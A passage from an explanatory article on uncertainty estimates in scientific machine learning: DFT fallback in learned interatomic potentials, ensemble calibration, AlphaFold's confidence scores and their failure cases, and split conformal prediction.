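3. The program compares the largest uncertainty with a threshold.
4. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the program accepts the forces and moves the atoms. Otherwise it pauses the simulation and runs DFT.
5. After a DFT calculation, the program adds the forces on the most uncertain atoms to the training data and refits the model.
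6. The simulation resumes.

FLARE's model is a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts by comparing new cases with stored ones. Its uncertainty has two parts, ignorance and noise. Ignorance grows as an atom's surroundings depart from those in the training data. Noise is the error that remains even in familiar surroundings, because the model leaves out distant atoms and interactions among more than three atoms. FLARE runs DFT when the ignorance exceeds the noise, or a chosen multiple of it.

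In a 10-picosecond simulation of 32 aluminium atoms (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second), FLARE ran DFT often during the first 30 or so steps and then rarely. Halfway through, the researchers melted the crystal. FLARE then called DFT often again, since atoms in a liquid have different surroundings, but the whole simulation needed fewer than 100 calls. A simulation 100 times as long, of an aluminium crystal with one atom missing, needed no DFT after the first 400 picoseconds. It ran over 300 times faster than it would have with DFT at every step.

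*Origins of Pressure-Enhanced Thermal Transport in Organic Semiconductors* (2026) describes a similar loop in the widely used DFT program VASP, with a threshold that adjusts during the simulation. *On-the-fly Δ-machine learned force fields for warm dense matter* (Bhowmik, Pask and Suryanarayana, 2026) applies the idea to carbon at 100,000 to 2 million kelvin, extreme conditions of the kind found inside giant planets and in fusion experiments. Each of the main simulations had 500,000 steps, of which 68 to 138 (at most 0.028%) used DFT. The simulations ran 678 to 2,570 times faster than they would have with DFT alone. At 200,000 kelvin, one DFT step took 24 hours of processor time and one step with the learned model took 23 seconds. Running DFT throughout would have taken about 1,370 processor-years, compared with about seven processor-months with the learned model.

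### Errors that the threshold lets through

A low rate of DFT calls does not show that the accepted predictions are accurate. Bhowmik and colleagues also ran the standard form of their method, which learns the whole force from data. It called DFT about as rarely, but its predicted forces at the steps where it did were wrong by 36% to 78% on average.

The program had flagged those steps, so the DFT forces replaced the bad predictions. But the accepted steps had problems too. In the hotter simulations, some atoms came within 0.05 ångströms (5 trillionths of a metre) of each other, several times closer than they should. The training data contained no pairs that close, which implies that the program had accepted these arrangements without running DFT on them.

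The threshold rule probably contributed. After each retraining, the program sets the threshold just above the model's largest uncertainty at the next step. It therefore runs DFT only when the uncertainty rises above its recent level, even if errors at that level are already large. Averages over the simulation did not reveal the problem either. The pressure was within 1.7% of the DFT value, the viscosity within 7.5% and the rate of diffusion within about 11%.

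Bhowmik and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a legible theory. The Yukawa model describes the repulsion between two ions at a distance r as

V(r) = c + A e^(−μr) / r

Here A is the strength of the repulsion, μ describes how quickly the surrounding electrons screen it, and c is a constant shift in energy. The learned model then only has to supply the difference between this formula and DFT. Average force errors fell to between 1.9% and 7.1%, with a similar number of DFT calls, and the atoms no longer came unphysically close. The formula alone underestimated the pressure by 7% to 22%.

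### Why networks disagree, and why they can agree on a wrong answer

Both of these systems calculate their uncertainty from a formula. Ordinary neural networks have no such formula, so researchers train several networks, called a deep ensemble or, often among chemists, a committee, and use the spread of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reports that a committee typically has three to eight networks. It describes one that learned from just 814 reference calculations to simulate liquid water, several forms of ice and the boundary between water and air.

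The networks disagree because many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well, and networks that start from different random weights end up with different sets. Training brings all their predictions closer to the same DFT values where there are data, but their predictions can differ elsewhere.

The limits of this signal follow from an identity. For S networks with predictions y₁ to y_S and mean ȳ, and a true value t,

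(1/S) Σₛ (yₛ − t)² = (ȳ − t)² + (1/S) Σₛ (yₛ − ȳ)²

The average squared error of the networks' predictions equals the squared error of their mean plus their spread. A program can calculate the spread without knowing the energy given by density functional theory (DFT), but it needs that energy to calculate the error of the mean. Suppose three networks predict energies of 2, 3 and 4 electronvolts (eV). Their spread is the same whatever DFT gives, but their mean is wrong by 0.5 eV if DFT gives 3.5 eV and by 5 eV if DFT gives 8 eV.

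Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, found such shared errors in networks that model carbon. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways, for example by varying the starting weights or resampling the training data. All four methods worked acceptably on structures like those in the training data. The researchers then stretched and compressed crystals of diamond, graphite and graphene. As the crystals became less like the training data, the spread of the networks' predictions at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or even fell. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay outside the uncertainty range. The networks predicted that the energy of stretched diamond would level off, when it should rise.

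The cause is still unclear. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that, far from the data, the networks' internal signals reach their maximum values and stop responding to changes in the input. They found this saturation in strongly compressed graphene, but also near graphene's normal spacing, where the predictions were good.

FLARE's uncertainty also has an upper limit, and Vandermause and colleagues found that it substantially underestimated the error on very distorted structures. This did little harm to the loop, because the uncertainty was still above the threshold for running DFT. If an ensemble's spread falls back below the threshold on such structures, DFT does not run.

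Even networks with different designs can share errors. *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which molecular structures to send to DFT, using three ready-made potentials. Each selection method was scored from 0 (no better than random) to 1 (perfect ranking of the errors). On one set of molecules, the user's version of DFT differed from the versions that had produced the potentials' training data. The potentials therefore tended to give the same wrong values, and committees of the three scored only 0.14 to 0.27. A small network trained to predict the errors from molecular structure scored 0.82 to 0.89. One of the committee methods had learned from the same DFT-labelled examples as this network but still did poorly. When the versions of DFT closely matched, that committee method scored slightly higher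 than the structure-based network.

Another approach, which does not depend on disagreement between models, is to measure directly how far a structure lies from the training data. Chepkasov and colleagues describe an "extrapolation grade" for one family of potentials. A grade above 1 means that the model is extrapolating, and a grade above about 10 means that the structure is too unusual to trust the model's prediction even temporarily.

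### Ensembles and single-model scores for general-purpose potentials

The newest potentials cover most of the periodic table and are trained on up to hundreds of millions of structures. Training several from scratch usually takes too much computation, as *BLIPs* (2025) notes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead combined eleven existing potentials from different developers. Their paper, *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, compares the weighted spread of their predictions with the learned confidence score of a single potential, Orb.

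On more than a million test structures, the two methods ranked the errors equally well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect), but they differed on the worst errors. Some of Orb's predictions with moderate confidence had force errors above 10 eV per ångström, a hundred times the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues treat as acceptable. With the typical force error kept below 0.06, the ensemble could answer about 80% of cases and Orb only about 40%.

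This last comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because it used the average forecast of eleven potentials in one case and Orb's own predictions in the other. Liu and colleagues also chose the number of potentials by its performance on the same test set, but the correlation was still between 0.82 and 0.92 on other collections of materials. For an alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding fewer than 5% of the structures reduced the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1. For carbon, however, errors remained high even after the ensemble had discarded many uncertain structures.

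Using networks of different designs seems to matter for an ensemble's error estimates. Liu and colleagues cite earlier ensembles that used a single design and systematically underestimated their errors, including one made of five versions of a potential called MatterSim.

### Rescaling uncertainties after training

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still be too small or too large. Researchers often correct its size after training, without changing the predictions. In the simplest method, they run the potential on structures with known DFT results and divide each error by the stated uncertainty. If the errors are typically twice the stated uncertainty, they multiply later uncertainties by two.

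This works best when the new structures resemble those used for the correction. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports that such a correction reduced miscalibration in the vast majority of tests on familiar data. The improvement was usually smaller when the correction used a more mixed set of structures.

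In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) tested ensembles of ten networks on two kinds of distribution shift. They grouped the predictions by stated variance V, compared V with the mean squared error E in each group, and used the average of |V − E| / V as the calibration error. If errors are three times the stated uncertainty, E is nine times V and the calibration error is 8.

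Calibration hardly changed for molecules absent from the training data, but for higher-energy arrangements of familiar molecules, the calibration error rose about fourfold in one set of ensembles and sevenfold in another. The ensembles still identified which of these arrangements had the largest errors, better than they did on familiar data, but they badly underestimated how large the errors were. A correction fitted to the familiar arrangements did not fix this. For example, if errors are twice the stated uncertainty on familiar arrangements and seven times the stated uncertainty on new ones, the correction doubles the uncertainty, which is still 3.5 times too small for the new arrangements.

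As with Chow's rule, a good ranking is enough to pick the 500 most doubtful structures, but a fixed threshold works only if the uncertainties are also the right size.

A single factor also fails when different atoms need different corrections. In one dataset in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), the force uncertainties fell into separate clusters for different elements. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) instead lets the factor depend on each atom's surroundings. This greatly improved the correlation between uncertainty and error on MACE-MP-0, a general-purpose potential, but the method gives up the guaranteed coverage of standard conformal prediction.

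More flexible corrections can remove useful information, too. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) describes a correction that adjusts for the number of atoms. With this correction, the gap in uncertainty between familiar nickel–aluminium crystals and unfamiliar ones with a missing atom shrank as the crystals got larger.

Multiplying every uncertainty by the same number cannot change their order. In the carbon tests, the error grew as a crystal was compressed further, but the uncertainty fell. Rescaling would therefore still leave the worst predictions with lower uncertainties than better ones.

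### What the fallback costs

Abstention is unusually practical here for several reasons. The program runs the fallback without waiting for an expert or an experiment. Each calculation also becomes training data, so the model is less likely to need the fallback for similar atoms later. And DFT rests on quantum mechanics, whereas in a field without an established theory, abstaining might start a long search. In weather forecasting, the physics-based fallback was sometimes less reliable than the network, but DFT cannot be less accurate than the network by the standard used in training, because the network is trained to reproduce DFT results.

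How many DFT calculations this approach avoids depends on the task. A simulation passes through many similar arrangements, so retraining on one DFT calculation can improve the predictions for thousands of later steps. Ryu and colleagues instead screened varied molecules without retraining their potentials. To remove about 70% of the total error, their method sent 57.8% of the structures to DFT, and even with a perfect ranking of the errors it would have sent 54.4%. Building the training set can also take a lot of computation. *First-Principles Atomistic Structure and Dynamics of Polyethylene During High-Pressure Radical Polymerization* (2026) used 99,074 calculations with a more demanding version of DFT.

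Replacing only some predictions can make a result worse. Suppose DFT gives two shapes of a molecule energies of 0 and 1 eV, and the network gives them 3 and 4 eV. The network correctly ranks the first shape as more stable, because it overestimates both energies by 3 eV. If the program replaces only the second prediction with the DFT value, the energies become 3 and 1 eV and the ranking is wrong. Ryu and colleagues saw this effect in three of their tests, where partial use of DFT made it harder to identify each molecule's most stable shape.

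The fallback may also be unavailable in the simulation that matters most. Vandermause and colleagues trained a model of silver iodide on 48 atoms, using 39 DFT calculations, and then used a faster version of it to simulate 10,976 atoms. If computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, one DFT calculation on the larger system would take about 12 million times as long as one on the smaller. They compared the result with experiments instead. The model predicted that silver ions would begin to move freely between 400 and 450 kelvin, and the measured transition is at 420 kelvin.

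### Errors in density functional theory

DFT is itself an approximation, and researchers use many versions of it with different errors. A network's uncertainty normally describes how far its prediction may be from the version it learned from, not how far that version may be from reality. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, compared a common version, PBE, and a network trained on PBE data with reference values, mostly from experiments:

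| Property | Typical error of PBE | Typical error of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to separate a molecule into atoms (eV per atom) | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Energy to separate a solid into atoms (eV per atom) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Spacing of the crystal lattice (ångströms) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Resistance to compression (gigapascals) | 16.5 | 18.4 |

The network adds substantial errors of its own to the two energies, so running PBE instead would improve those predictions. For the lattice spacing, the network is typically no less accurate than PBE, so running PBE would not bring the prediction closer to the measured value.

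Kellner and colleagues therefore trained networks on five versions of DFT and combined them with different weights. They used measured properties of molecules and solids to set the spread between the combinations' predictions. They then simulated 21 liquids, whose properties they had not used for this calibration. The spread generally grew with the errors in density, some of which exceeded 10%. It was less reliable for the energy needed to separate a solid into atoms, where the smallest stated uncertainties were about half as large as they should have been.

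Three of the five versions of DFT belong to the PBE family, and the other two differ only in a correction for weak attractions between atoms, so the five may share errors that the spread does not reveal. Researchers can still treat a large spread as a reason to use a more accurate quantum method. Tolloso and colleagues used one such method, coupled cluster, as the reference for their networks. Its results are much scarcer than those from DFT, and the team trained the networks on 5,000 coupled-cluster energies and 50,000 from DFT.

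## AlphaFold and a network's score for its own accuracy

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has an extra output that predicts the accuracy of its main one, so it does not need an ensemble to estimate its error. The main output is the three-dimensional structure of a protein, a chain of amino acids (called residues once they are part of the chain) that usually folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In X-ray crystallography, researchers measure a map of electron density and fit a model of the atoms into it. They deposit the models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which supplied AlphaFold's training data.

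*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2. In a blind test on newly solved structures, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. DeepMind has since released more than 200 million predicted structures. Experiments had determined the structures of only about 100,000 proteins when AlphaFold 2 appeared, so for most predictions the network's score for its own accuracy is the only guide to how accurate they are.

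### How the scores work

The local score, pLDDT, is a prediction of a measure called the local distance difference test (LDDT). *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* defines LDDT using the distances between all pairs of atoms that lie close together in the experimental structure, usually within 15 Å. LDDT is the average of the shares of those distances that the predicted structure reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the four shares around a residue are 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%, its LDDT is 75.

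During training, AlphaFold calculates the true LDDT of each residue by comparing the predicted structure with the experimental one. A small network learns to predict this number from AlphaFold's internal representation of the residue. When a new protein has no experimental structure to compare with, the network's output serves as the estimate. *Fold or flop* (2026) gives the usual bands as very high confidence from 90, high from 70, low from 50 and very low below 50.

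Many proteins have several compact parts, or domains. AlphaFold can predict each domain accurately but put them in the wrong positions relative to each other, so a good local score does not mean that the whole structure is right. For residues i and j, the predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates how far j would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at i. A low PAE between residues in different domains means that AlphaFold predicts little error in how the domains fit together. *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* (2025) treats values below 5 Å as confident.

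For complexes of several molecules, the main score is ipTM. It converts each aligned error e into a credit between 0 and 1:

credit = 1 / (1 + (e/d₀)²)

The constant d₀ depends on the size of the complex and is about 5 Å for 180 residues. At that size, an error of 1 Å gets a credit of 0.96, 5 Å gets 0.5, and 20 Å gets 0.06. For each residue i, the program averages the expected credit over the residues of the other molecules, and ipTM is the highest of these averages. Users commonly accept an interface with an ipTM above 0.8 and reject one below 0.6.

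AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers trained the model's confidence scores. Like GenCast, AlphaFold 3 starts from random noise and refines it in steps. Training normally covers one step at a time, which leaves no finished structure to score. The developers therefore ran a shortened version of the whole process during training, compared the result with the experimental structure and trained the confidence scores on the errors.

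None of these numbers is the probability that a structure is correct. An ipTM of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of complexes with that score are right, and it has no guaranteed error rate like the one conformal prediction offers for designed proteins. The scores also don't measure whether two molecules bind at all, because AlphaFold 3 has to place every molecule the user names, even if they don't bind.

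### Discarding regions below a threshold

With pLDDT, a biologist can reject part of a prediction and keep the rest. *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* (2024) describes how crystallographers trim AlphaFold models and split them into domains before using them to interpret X-ray data. A common pLDDT cutoff for trimming is 70.

The share of residues that a confidence cutoff removes depends on the organism. AlphaFold predicts 73% of residues in the bacterium *E. coli* with very high confidence, but only 36% in human proteins, and 42% of human residues score below 70. Many of those low-scoring residues probably belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. A low score can therefore reflect a property of the protein as well as gaps in what the network has learned.

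The cutoff matters more for AlphaFold 3 than for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 showed disordered regions as loose ribbons that a biologist could recognise by eye, but AlphaFold 3 generates structures by refining noise, which can produce compact, plausible-looking structure in those regions. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 typically gives this invented structure very low confidence, so the cutoff removes most of it.

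DeepMind has also used the score to select training data. Jumper and colleagues had an early version of AlphaFold 2 predict about 350,000 structures, kept the high-confidence ones and trained a new network on them together with the experimental data. The new network was considerably more accurate, which would be unlikely if the score were a poor guide to accuracy.

### Confident predictions against experimental maps

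On average, pLDDT is close to the accuracy it predicts. For 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, Jumper and colleagues fitted the line

true LDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a score of 90 had a true LDDT of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for large errors in individual cases.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) measured those errors residue by residue. They superimposed each prediction on the experimental model and measured the distance between matching backbone atoms. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

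| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error (Å) | Residues wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The score ranks residues well, but 86% of the residues in the sample were in the top band. That band therefore contained about two-thirds of all errors above 2 Å, so discarding every residue that scored below 90 would have left most of those errors in the sample.

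Some of these errors are not evidence against pLDDT, because it scores only local accuracy. If a long protein bends slightly more than predicted, residues at one end can be 2 Å out of place even though they are positioned correctly relative to their neighbors. When Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for such gradual distortions, the typical difference between predicted and experimental structures fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å.

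Other errors were local. Each residue has a side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone and often contacts other molecules. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the experimental model. That model is itself an interpretation of the data, so Terwilliger and colleagues also checked the side chains against 102 electron density maps computed without it. At least 7% were clearly incompatible with the maps, compared with 2% for models of the same protein from another crystal. The rate was also 7% among residues named in the original publications, often because of their role in the protein's function.

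### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two different folds. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 of them, most of which probably had both folds in AlphaFold's training data. They generated more than 280,000 structures with AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two methods for making AlphaFold 2's predictions more varied. These structures included both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins. They then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data, and both folds appeared for only one of the seven.

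The confidence scores made it harder to choose the correct structures. The most successful method, AF-cluster, groups related protein sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group. About 30% of its predictions matched neither known fold, but this rose to nearly 70% among its highest-ranked predictions. It found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but only 7 of these were high-confidence predictions. A biologist who kept only the high-confidence structures would therefore have lost some correct folds and been left with structures that no experiment has shown.

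Some of those shapes might be real intermediates between the two folds. Chakravarty and colleagues searched about 1,400 predictions for two known intermediates of one protein and found neither.

They also found evidence that AlphaFold 2 had memorised some structures. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH forms helices when the protein is inactive and sheets when it is active. In isolation, that end forms sheets. The researchers gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of this end, without the related sequences from which it normally infers contacts between residues, and all 25 predictions were helical. The network had apparently learned to associate the sequence with the helical structure in the archive.

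A high pLDDT can still be justified for the fold that AlphaFold predicts, because the score does not measure whether the protein has other folds. The limitation has persisted in newer models. AlphaFold 3 predicts a closed shape for the protein cereblon with or without a ligand, although the protein is open without one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that current models still tend to produce a single dominant shape.

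### Ligands unlike those in the training data

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, on 2,600 protein–ligand complexes newer than their training data. It matched each complex with the most similar one in the training data, judged by the protein's binding pocket and the ligand's pose (its position and shape in the pocket). All four models became less accurate as the similarity fell.

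The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder to predict. Docking programs, which place a ligand by estimating its physical interactions with a given protein structure, did about equally well at every level of similarity when they had the correct pocket shape. When a close match existed, copying the ligand's pose from it came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Training on more data did not clearly help with unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more training structures than Boltz-1 but was no better on them.

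The scores kept much of their ability to distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Škrinjar and colleagues took 250 correct and 250 incorrect predictions at each level of similarity to the training data and used ipTM to classify them. Boltz-1's score classified 70% to 90% correctly, and the other models' scores up to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. These rates did not depend on similarity to the training data.

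A user would still be misled more often on unfamiliar complexes, because more of the predictions are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 75% of correct predictions and rejects 75% of incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct, it accepts 60 correct and 5 incorrect predictions, so 92% of the accepted predictions are right. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 15 correct and 20 incorrect predictions, so 43% are right. The test doesn't show this effect, a case of label shift, because its groups are equal in size.

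Thresholds do not carry over between models either. The ipTM value that best separated correct poses from wrong ones was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so the customary 0.8 would accept many wrong poses from some of them. Among 25 predictions for the same complex, the one ranked highest by score was usually not much better than one picked at random. Antibodies are an exception. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's top-ranked prediction of how an antibody binds its target kept improving as they generated up to 1,000 sets of candidates.

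Two other tests from 2026 found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training data. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 489 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å, compared with 40% for a docking program, and did well even on ligands that had little chemical resemblance to earlier ones. Its ligand pLDDT ranked a good pose above a bad one 76% of the time.

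However, Mac1 itself was familiar, since the archive already held up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 structures, and most of the new ligands belonged to four chemical families. Kim and colleagues also compared the ligands' chemical formulas, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared their poses. A ligand can be chemically new and still bind in a well-known way, which would explain much of the disagreement.

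Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets, from families absent from its training data. Fewer than half of the ligand poses were correct (within 2.5 Å of the experimental ones), but among those with ipTM above 0.95, more than 75% were. Some ligands bind outside the receptor's main pocket, and whenever the model wrongly placed one of these in the main pocket, ipTM was below 0.80. The receptor's pLDDT was almost useless here, probably because nearly all the receptor structures were accurate.

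Whether confidence falls on unfamiliar complexes depends on the model and the molecules. *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* reports that none of AlphaFold 3's predictions had an ipTM above 0.8 in a test on disordered protein regions unlike the training data. But *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026) found that Boltz-2 gave an ipTM above 0.8 to nearly all complexes of proteins with aptamers (short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target), including several it had predicted badly.

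Confidence in a pose is also poor evidence that a molecule binds. Kim and colleagues applied AlphaFold 3 to hundreds of molecules that chemists had tested after docking proposed them for three other proteins. Its ligand pLDDT ranked a binder above a non-binder 56%, 60% and 46% of the time for the three proteins, compared with 71% to 79% for the docking scores.

### Binding sites that no longer fit the ligand

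Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered proteins so that their ligands should no longer bind. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues in contact with ATP in three ways:

- to glycine, which has almost no side chain, so that the usual contacts disappear;
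- to phenylalanine, whose bulky side chains fill the pocket;
- to residues with opposite properties, such as a large one in place of a small one.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four models placed ATP much as before. With phenylalanine, some moved it but still placed it towards the old pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized it. However, all the models except RoseTTAFold All-Atom also kept the ligand almost exactly in place after every change to MEK1, a second enzyme that was not in the training data.

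Masters and colleagues then altered 285 complexes in the same three ways and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, the ligand stayed in its original pose in 42% to 52% of cases, compared with 78% for the unaltered proteins. The share was similar at other confidence levels, so a stricter threshold would not have removed these predictions.

To check that binding really was impossible, the researchers simulated the forces between the atoms in CDK2 and estimated how often ATP would be in the pocket:

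| Binding site | Probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Opposite properties | 0.00 |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since ATP can still bind to the backbone. The models clearly fail on the other two changes. Masters and colleagues did not simulate the 285 complexes, and the ligand may still bind in some of them.

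In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it harder for the sugar to bind its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group. The researchers had taken this as the right response, but in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time. Binding fell to 6% with the second group and to zero with the third. Boltz-1 made the opposite error, leaving the sugar close to the original site even with all the groups added.

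### Why the score fails together with the prediction

AlphaFold calculates the structure and the score from the same internal representation of the input. Call the representation h and the accuracy of the structure A. Training makes the score approximate an average:

score(h) ≈ average of A over training cases with representation h

If a new case has nearly the same h as a familiar one, the network gives it nearly the same structure and score. If the relation between h and A has changed, the structure can be wrong while the score stays high, because the score still reflects the old relation.

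The altered binding sites are probably an example of this. In addition to the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 3 uses related sequences and known structures that it finds in databases. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues probably won't change the search results. Much of the input then stays the same, even though the chemistry of the pocket is completely different.

The score is more useful when the input shows signs of the problem and the training data contain similar failures, as with disordered regions and proteins with few known relatives. However, the training data include few proteins with two known folds and only protein–ligand complexes that formed, so they provide no examples of ligands that fail to bind. Škrinjar and colleagues note that pharmaceutical companies hold records of molecules that do not bind. Training on these might teach a model to lower its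 confidence, but only for the kinds of failure in the records.

### Checks from outside the network

An electron density map can expose errors in a prediction whatever its confidence score, because the map comes from measurements of the protein itself. It also makes a wrong prediction less harmful, since crystallographers use the prediction as a starting point and rebuild it where it doesn't fit the map. But someone must first grow and measure a crystal, and the result describes the protein only under the conditions in that crystal.

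Physical calculations can check a network's prediction without a new crystal, and their errors track the network's less closely than a similar network's do. In the Mac1 tests, the sizes of AlphaFold 3's errors correlated at 0.72 with Chai-1's and at only 0.45 with the docking program's. Agreement between two similar networks is therefore weaker evidence that a prediction is right than agreement between a network and a docking program.

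But docking was also less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on Mac1, so it is more useful as a fallback for doubtful predictions than as a replacement for all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested two physics-based programs on 84 receptor complexes in which Boltz had found the right pocket but the wrong pose. The programs produced a good pose among their top five for 45 of these. They mostly failed where the predicted receptor left no room for the ligand. Some of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells both programs.

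The same team tried a stricter test, which uses the predicted structure to calculate how strongly a series of related ligands should bind and compares the results with measured strengths. They first ran it on experimental structures, where it gave a clear signal for only 14 of 27 series. On Boltz's structures for those 14, the test rejected seven, all with misplaced ligands, and passed seven, two of which also had the ligand in the wrong pose. One of these ligands was upside down, with an average error of 9.74 Å, and passed because the chemical changes being compared were near its symmetrical middle. In the other series, binding strength depended mainly on how poorly the ligands mix with water, so the test could predict it without the right pose.

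## Conformal prediction for new molecules and designed proteins

AlphaFold's confidence scores have no guaranteed error rate, but conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the early 2000s, can add one to any predictor. It produces intervals or sets of labels, and the user chooses the coverage, which is the share of them that contain the true answer. The guarantee requires new molecules to be exchangeable with those already measured, which often fails in chemistry and protein engineering because researchers want predictions for different ones.

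### Ranking a new error among old ones

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished model f and n calibration cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on. If the user accepts a miss rate of α, the method has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's error on each calibration case, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
2. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call this error q.
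3. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose a chemist has 99 calibration molecules and wants 90% coverage. Then k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval. If that error is 0.8 and the model predicts 6.3 for a new molecule, the interval runs from 5.5 to 7.1.

To see why this works, suppose the chemist later measures the new molecule and adds its error to the list, which now has 100 entries. If the 100 molecules are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is smaller than the 90th smallest calibration error and the true value lies inside the interval.

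The formula uses n + 1 because the new error also takes a place in the list. With only eight calibration molecules, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the method sets q to infinity and the interval contains every possible value.

This argument does not depend on how the model computes its predictions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) stress in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the guarantee holds for any regression method. That makes conformal prediction attractive for opaque predictors, but it also means good coverage is not evidence of a good model. A model that predicts the same value for every molecule would also reach 90% coverage, with intervals too wide to be useful.

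The interval's width can vary between molecules if the chemist divides each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, σ(x). *Beyond Heuristics*, which applies conformal prediction to chemical properties, uses intervals of the form f(x) ± q·σ(x). The spread of an ensemble's predictions or a learned confidence score can supply σ(x). If that estimate is poor, the intervals will be too wide for some molecules and too narrow for others, but their average coverage will still be 90%. For classification, conformal prediction scores how badly each possible label fits and keeps the labels whose scores are no higher than q.

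### What the average can hide

The guaranteed 90% coverage is partly an average over calibration sets. One set of 99 molecules might give intervals that cover 87% of new molecules, and another 93%. The standard deviation of this coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 molecules and 0.3 points for sets of 9,999.

Coverage is also an average over new cases, so, like calibration, it can be good overall and poor in a subgroup. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's intervals for how far a drug will lower blood pressure have 95% coverage overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that has memorised its training data. If 90% of the cases it is given were in that data, it can reach 90% coverage by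 getting all of those right and every other case wrong.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each input x separately:

P(true value is in the interval | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x

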